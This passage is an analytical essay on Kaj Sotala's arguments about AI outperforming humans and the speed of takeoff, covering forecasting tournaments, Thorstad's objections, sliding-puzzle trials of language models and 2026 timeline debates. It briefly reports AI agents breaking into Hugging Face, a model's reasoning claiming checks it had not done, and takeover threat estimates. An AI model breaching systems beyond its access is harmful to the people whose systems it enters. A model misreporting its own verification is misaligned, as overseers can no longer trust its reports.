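Bill Hibbard, a critic of the idea of explosive growth, had argued that knowledge requires interaction with the world, and that interaction takes time. Sotala answers that recorded material can also provide feedback. Chess players spend more time guessing the moves in grandmasters' published games and checking their guesses than they spend playing. AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from playing against itself. He concedes that a computer can simulate Go perfectly but not people, so an AI would have to test its model of human behavior against outside data, such as the huge amount of conversation online. Physics would probably need new experiments, but mathematics and software security might not. An AI could start with whatever was quickest to learn.

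Sotala concludes that AI has "a reasonable chance" of substantially outperforming people in many domains. On speed, he says only that the development of significant real-world capabilities in a relatively brief time "cannot be ruled out". Development could be very fast if the remaining improvements enlarged simulations or added lines of attention, and slower if they required new ideas. He leaves aside how other AI systems of the time might detect or resist a general AI.

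In his draft, Sotala went further, writing that he had found no practical lower bound on the time needed and that takeovers within "mere days or weeks" remained plausible. Removing both statements improved the revised manuscript, because failing to find a minimum time isn't evidence that the time will be short. Neither version gives a probability or a date.

### Do the findings carry over to machines?

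The research on feedback seems to apply well to AI. Machines also learn fastest where they can check their answers, and de Neufville (2026) notes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, one of the fields Sotala expected AI to master early. The research on differences between people applies less well, because people win patents and tenured posts partly by outcompeting other people, so these measures can't show how much a mind far outside the human range would gain. Sotala hoped that AI would learn from less data than people need, but language models reached their present level by training on far more text than anyone could read.

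Forecasting tournaments now offer a fairly direct test of the simulation argument. A typical AI forecaster, as Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes it, is a general-purpose model inside a program that guides it through a long research process and advises it when to create subagents. This is close to the parallel lines of attention that Sotala imagined. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' average score relative to the professionals, where zero is a tie:

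| Round | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win by a statistically significant margin? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals' summer lead was tiny compared with the variation between questions (p = 0.935). Four individual professionals still beat every bot, but professionals took only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

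The benchmark ForecastBench compares AI with superforecasters, the group from Tetlock's project, rather than with these professionals. De Neufville reports that the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, announced in July 2026 that the best AI systems had probably reached parity, meaning their results were statistically indistinguishable from those of skilled humans. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

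De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, explains the change much as Sotala might have. Human forecasters rely on judgment where a full analysis would take too long. An AI can do a week of his research in half an hour, so it can base nearly every part of a forecast on historical frequencies and detailed analysis. But adding more forecasters does not always help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. Pooling separate bots differs from having subagents share their findings, but the result also suggests that the quality of the analysis matters more than the amount.

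Sotala was right that machines could become very good at this kind of prediction. The results don't yet confirm that they can do much better than the best people, and both sides of the original argument would expect parity at some point. If AI forecasters stay level with the best humans for years despite much more computing power, that would support Lawrence's view that the world itself sets the limit. Sotala's view would gain support if they became clearly better than humans, especially on questions several years out.

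### Thorstad's objection to rapid growth

Even a lot of room above human level wouldn't show that AI could cross it quickly. The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on speed in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022), where he challenges the idea that an intelligence explosion will carry AI orders of magnitude beyond people. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. He doesn't discuss Sotala's paper, and his objections don't affect most of it, since AI could outperform people in many domains without an intelligence explosion.

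He does question one step, in which AI speeds up its own development by improving its algorithms. One reason is that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteenfold, and Moore's law held only because companies spent far more on research. Another reason is that bottlenecks limit the speedup. If nobody can speed up a tenth of the process, the whole can reach at most ten times its original pace, just as the human share of the work limits the speedup in the 2015 survey's formula. Energy, materials, factories and the laws of physics impose further limits.

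Thorstad also cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reserves. This bears on Sotala's suggestion that moderately larger simulations could bring drastic gains in capability. Sotala had support from Yudkowsky, who pointed out that the human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But Yudkowsky also thought that evolution must have improved the brain's design, so the comparison is a better argument for new algorithms than for larger simulations. Thompson's result also has a weakness, because whether an improvement is linear depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings are built so that each 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in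 the odds of winning.

Falling research productivity doesn't settle the matter either. Moore's law continued for decades because research effort grew fast enough to offset the decline, and AI that can do research adds to that effort. The outcome depends on whether AI's contribution grows faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad replies that even a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds of self-improvement, though he allows that it may not much hinder research that goes only slightly beyond current knowledge. His case is therefore strongest against an AI that surpasses humans by several orders of magnitude, and weaker against one that moves quickly from human level to somewhat above it. The latter might still be dangerous, given Sotala's later argument that a few crucial capabilities could be enough for a catastrophe.

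Thorstad and Sotala also differ over how much evidence is enough. Thorstad holds that claims this extraordinary need many excellent reasons, and that it isn't enough if they merely "fail to be ruled out by our evidence". Sotala's conclusion about speed is almost exactly that the evidence doesn't rule out rapid development. Someone could accept both Thorstad's standard and Sotala's conclusion, and think rapid development unlikely but possible. Whether to prepare for it would then depend on how unlikely it is and how much harm it would do, and the research on human expertise can't supply either figure.

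## Trials of language models and the revisions that followed

Sotala could check his ideas against real systems once language models appeared, and at first the models made him doubt that AGI was near. In September 2023 he asked LessWrong readers how to talk about reasons for such doubts. A clear list of what AI lacked might help someone build AGI. But if AGI was distant and doubters stayed silent, people would live in needless fear and stop saving money, and safety researchers would neglect slow, foundational work and lose credibility when their forecasts failed. Some replies advised him to share his reasons only in private. Others thought the danger was small, because developers usually know what their systems lack but not how to fix it.

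By late 2024 he could also see how AGI might arrive fairly soon. A friend had called language models glorified search engines, and Sotala's answer, *What could plausibly take us from now to AGI within 10 years?*, drew on his 2017 division of expertise into pattern recognition and mental simulation. He wrote that language models essentially did pattern recognition but lacked mental simulation. Simulation lets a programmer with an unfamiliar problem run the code in their head. He thought it might not be hard to add. A network trained on the board game Othello had formed an internal representation of the board, and DeepMind had reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by joining a language model to a theorem prover. Evolution had also added simulation to pattern recognition, apparently without a sharp break.

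Someone replied that o1, an early reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of steps before it answers), already did this kind of simulation. Sotala agreed about mathematics, but thought very few domains could be simulated efficiently in writing.

On December 23, 2024, Sotala asked LessWrong for the strongest arguments for very short timelines. Some ten years earlier, he had guessed that abstract mathematics would take AI especially long to master. He said this had been falsified, probably around the time of the LessWrong question, since the discussion mentions OpenAI's newly previewed o3 model. He admitted that he had based the guess on little more than a sense that math is hard for people, and his 2017 paper had already suggested otherwise.

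### The sliding puzzle

Sotala published his trials of the models in April 2025, in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. He looked for tasks that should have been easy for the models, given what else they could do. In one, he gave five models a grid with six named pieces and three empty squares. A piece could move one square up, down, left or right into an empty square, and the models had to reach the target in as few moves as possible.

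| Row | Start | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Sun, Leaf, empty | Snake, Star, Flower |
| Middle | Bell, Snake, Star | empty, Sun, empty |
| Bottom | empty, Flower, empty | Leaf, empty, Bell |

The shortest solution takes 15 moves. Sun, Snake and Star each start two squares from their targets, counting along rows and columns, and Leaf, Bell and Flower each start three squares away, so every solution needs at least 2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15 moves. A reader working by hand, in plain text, found one that takes exactly 15. Bell goes down, Snake left and Flower right. Star and Flower then each go up one square, and Bell goes right twice into its corner. Leaf goes down twice and left, and Sun goes right and down. Finally, Star goes left, Flower up and Snake up.

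Claude Sonnet 3.7, in a mode that allows longer reasoning, gave a solution in which Snake moved onto Flower's square, and pieces vanished from one diagram and reappeared in the next. Its written reasoning repeatedly indicated that it had checked the answer. DeepSeek R1, o3-mini, Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 all moved a piece diagonally at some point. GPT-4.5 gave 30 as the minimum number of moves, and its only justification was that it had reasoned carefully. No legal solution can have 30 moves, because the pieces' distances from their targets total 15 at the start and each legal move changes that total by one, so the number of moves must be odd.

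Claude had the knowledge it needed but had not used it without a hint. When Sotala began by asking how one might find the shortest solution to this kind of puzzle, Claude named a suitable algorithm. He then supplied the pieces, and Claude wrote and ran a program that found the 15-move answer.

### Templates and the scaling crux

Sotala saw something similar with fiction. He wanted a character aged two or three, so he had Claude describe how a child that age thinks before it wrote the scene. The character was still too reflective. In a new chat, Claude estimated from the text that the child was between four and seven, and it easily made the child's thoughts younger when told to.

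To explain such failures, Sotala borrowed an idea from Thane Ruthenis. In this account, a language model finds the stored problem, or "template", that best matches the new one, fills in some details and solves that instead, whereas a person can build a new model of the actual problem and correct it until it fits. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis describes language models as competent at isolated problems whose solutions were in the training data, and at problems very similar to those. Sotala recognized the same error in himself, as he had once decided to pass the time during a power cut by playing a video game.

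Sotala expected models to keep improving on benchmarks and in mathematics, programming and logic, where computers can generate and check endless examples. He did not expect many novel results, or much generalization (success at tasks unlike those met in training), outside those domains. He thought AGI would require further breakthroughs because it has to cope with novelty. He seems to have softened this claim at some point, because in an audio version of his post he writes that current approaches "won't get us AGI" and does not mention breakthroughs.

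Sotala concluded that more scaling, meaning larger models trained on more data, wouldn't help much with these failures. Newer models did generalize better than older ones, but GPT-4.5 and larger models in general had disappointed him. If scaling began to improve generalization at its old rate again, he would think it more likely to lead to AGI.

### Three replies and a quick revision

One explanation, which a commenter credited to Gwern and Seth Herd, was that the models lacked memory. They stop learning once training ends, so they can't build on their own conclusions as people do. On this account, no breakthrough was needed, because developers were already adding memory systems. Sotala granted that a lack of memory might explain the failures he had described, but thought full AGI would need other abilities as well.

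Another commenter thought the models might merely be unreliable at such tasks and keep improving. Critics had often named something that language models couldn't do, and the next generation had done it a few months later. Sotala replied that he was instead predicting that developers could train models to do any task on his list, but that the models would then show "puzzling deficiencies" in other important tasks. He also pointed out that the opposite prediction, that the next model would finally stop relying on templates, had failed just as regularly.

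Sotala had been about 70% confident that reasoning models wouldn't change the overall picture, since a longer chain of reasoning doesn't help a model that is reasoning in the wrong direction. The reply that shifted his view compared the failures to optical illusions, which people can learn to work around if they get feedback. Training on long chains of reasoning could provide that feedback, and developers might still make the chains about twenty times longer.

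Sotala at first resisted, because extended reasoning had made no clear difference to Claude's fiction. Then he deliberately considered the other side, and noticed that doing so was a general-purpose habit that a model could learn too. A model could check its answer against each instruction in turn, or check whether anything it had written contradicted what came before. Claude could often correct a mistake once someone pointed it out, so it might only need to prompt itself. He cut his confidence to 30% at most.

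### Should later successes count?

Sotala wrote that his position would not change at all if a future model passed every test in the post. Developers might read the post and train their models on the tasks, and nobody doubted that such training would work. His view is reasonable for models trained after the post, because they might well pass whether or not they could generalize.

Some of the models that solved the puzzle came out too early to have learned from the post. Readers reported successes with o1, which OpenAI had released months before the post, and with o3 and o4-mini, which it released within days of it. At least two of the three wrote a search program, a step Claude had taken only after a hint. These results were some evidence against Sotala's view, though not all new models did as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the right kind of search but did not run it, and gave 23 as the answer.

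The trials were also informal. Sotala picked failures because they were striking and kept no count of successes on comparable tasks. Newer models have since replaced all those he tested. His prediction of further deficiencies has no date or number, so it falls short of the standard he and Armstrong set in their 2014 paper, that evidence should be able to refute a claim. A better test would give each generation of models new, unpublished tasks and count successes as well as failures. One commenter was already developing a similar test, in which models had to figure out randomly generated systems by experiment.

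### AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and superintelligence soon follows. In April 2026 Sotala explained why the scenario gave him little reason to expect this within one to three years. As developers added training data, more everyday tasks resembled something in it, but the models still failed fairly easily on tasks that differed enough. Explosive self-improvement would require something like genuine causal reasoning, which he thought the models had consistently failed to show. He saw "no progress" toward overcoming such limits, and quoted his scaling argument from the year before. This view is closer to the original post than to his concession in its comments that longer reasoning might solve nearly all of the failures.

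One of the scenario's authors had said it was faster than their own median forecast of the early 2030s. The group then moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), all the authors thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed its development. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

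### The dispute over well-specified tasks

Much of this change followed a report by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collected other reactions to the report, including alignment researcher Paul Christiano's warning that AIs might take over within six to twelve months.

Sotala wrote that these reactions made him "feel a bit crazy". METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, which have a clear standard for checking the result, and had warned that the acceleration might be limited to them. People can also do ill-specified tasks, which have no such standard. A superintelligence that beats people at every cognitive task would have to do these too, and faster progress on well-specified tasks doesn't automatically bring progress on ill-specified ones.

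He was almost certainly referring to the report on AI-assisted research that Davidson (2026) discussed on November 12 in *Updates from METR report*. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, the capability update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published for METR, appeared on November 20, after the AI Futures Project had already changed its forecasts. The earlier report contained some partly redacted evidence from inside Anthropic, which readers took to show that AI had roughly doubled the pace of research there.

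Perhaps the strongest reply to Sotala was that AI research may be mostly well specified. If models can do the research that leads to superintelligence, they don't need to be good at ill-specified tasks first. Another commenter found recent results in mathematics and computer science more persuasive than the METR report, because designing better algorithms is central to an intelligence explosion. The commenter had raised their probability that AI would outperform top experts within twelve months from about 10% to about 30%, assuming development continued at full speed.

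A member of the AI Futures Project questioned the distinction. He agreed that it is easier to train a model to do mathematics than to run a business, because practice at running a business costs more. But he wanted to see an argument that the two kinds of task need different skills, that models had barely improved at the second kind in five years, and that faster research wouldn't change this. A commenter answered with the example of asking a model to analyze an article. Earlier versions of Claude had tended to agree with the user, later ones disagreed with little reason, and the most recent did so less. To this commenter, it looked as if Anthropic was adjusting rules about when to disagree, while the model still had no coherent picture of the world to test the article against. This may be accurate, but it is one user's impression, much like the trials of 2025.

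Automating AI research would not guarantee a fast takeoff either. Davidson thinks the METR report strongly supports shorter timelines but only moderately supports an intelligence explosion. For an explosion, better AI must supply more research labor, that labor must speed up research even if computing power stays fixed, and the research must improve AI enough to keep the cycle accelerating. Research had already doubled in speed without running short of computing power, which counts against the strongest claims about bottlenecks, though a shortage could still slow it later.

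Sotala still considered AI dangerous despite his doubts about superintelligence. Taking over the world is an ill-specified task, so he saw no clear acceleration toward an AI that could do it by itself. But he thought progress on well-specified tasks could help someone make biological weapons, or worsen accidents like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He wrote that next time an AI might bring down critical infrastructure and kill many people before anyone shut it off.

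### The 2025 predictions in late 2026

Results in mathematics have refuted Sotala's prediction that models would produce few novel results. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. In November, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had once used as an example of a result whose date is hard to predict. These problems had no known solutions, so the results count against the idea that models only adapt stored solutions. They don't show that models generalize outside well-specified domains like mathematics.

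Progress on software has been faster than some close observers expected. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March she considered this much too conservative, because the record had risen from about five hours to about twelve (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In November Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

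Sotala had expected progress in this domain, and some people with shorter timelines also treat checkable tasks as a special case. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) raises its author's probability that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from 15% to just under 30%. But the big short-term gains it forecasts are for software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thinking.

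It is harder to judge whether scaling has returned, which Sotala said would change his mind. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's published figures for its own models that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This undermines the impression that base models had stalled. But the standard laws relating loss to scale would have predicted a slowdown, so much of the gain probably came from better methods. If so, it may be closer to the breakthroughs that Sotala thought necessary than to a return of scaling. The unseen text was also OpenAI's own code, so the figures are weak evidence about generalization to other kinds of work.

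There is much less evidence about ill-specified tasks, partly because success at them is hard to define. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, but this doesn't show that they are improving as quickly as in software. AI forecasters have also matched skilled humans on political questions, which is evidence of ability beyond mathematics and code, although each of those questions eventually has a definite answer.
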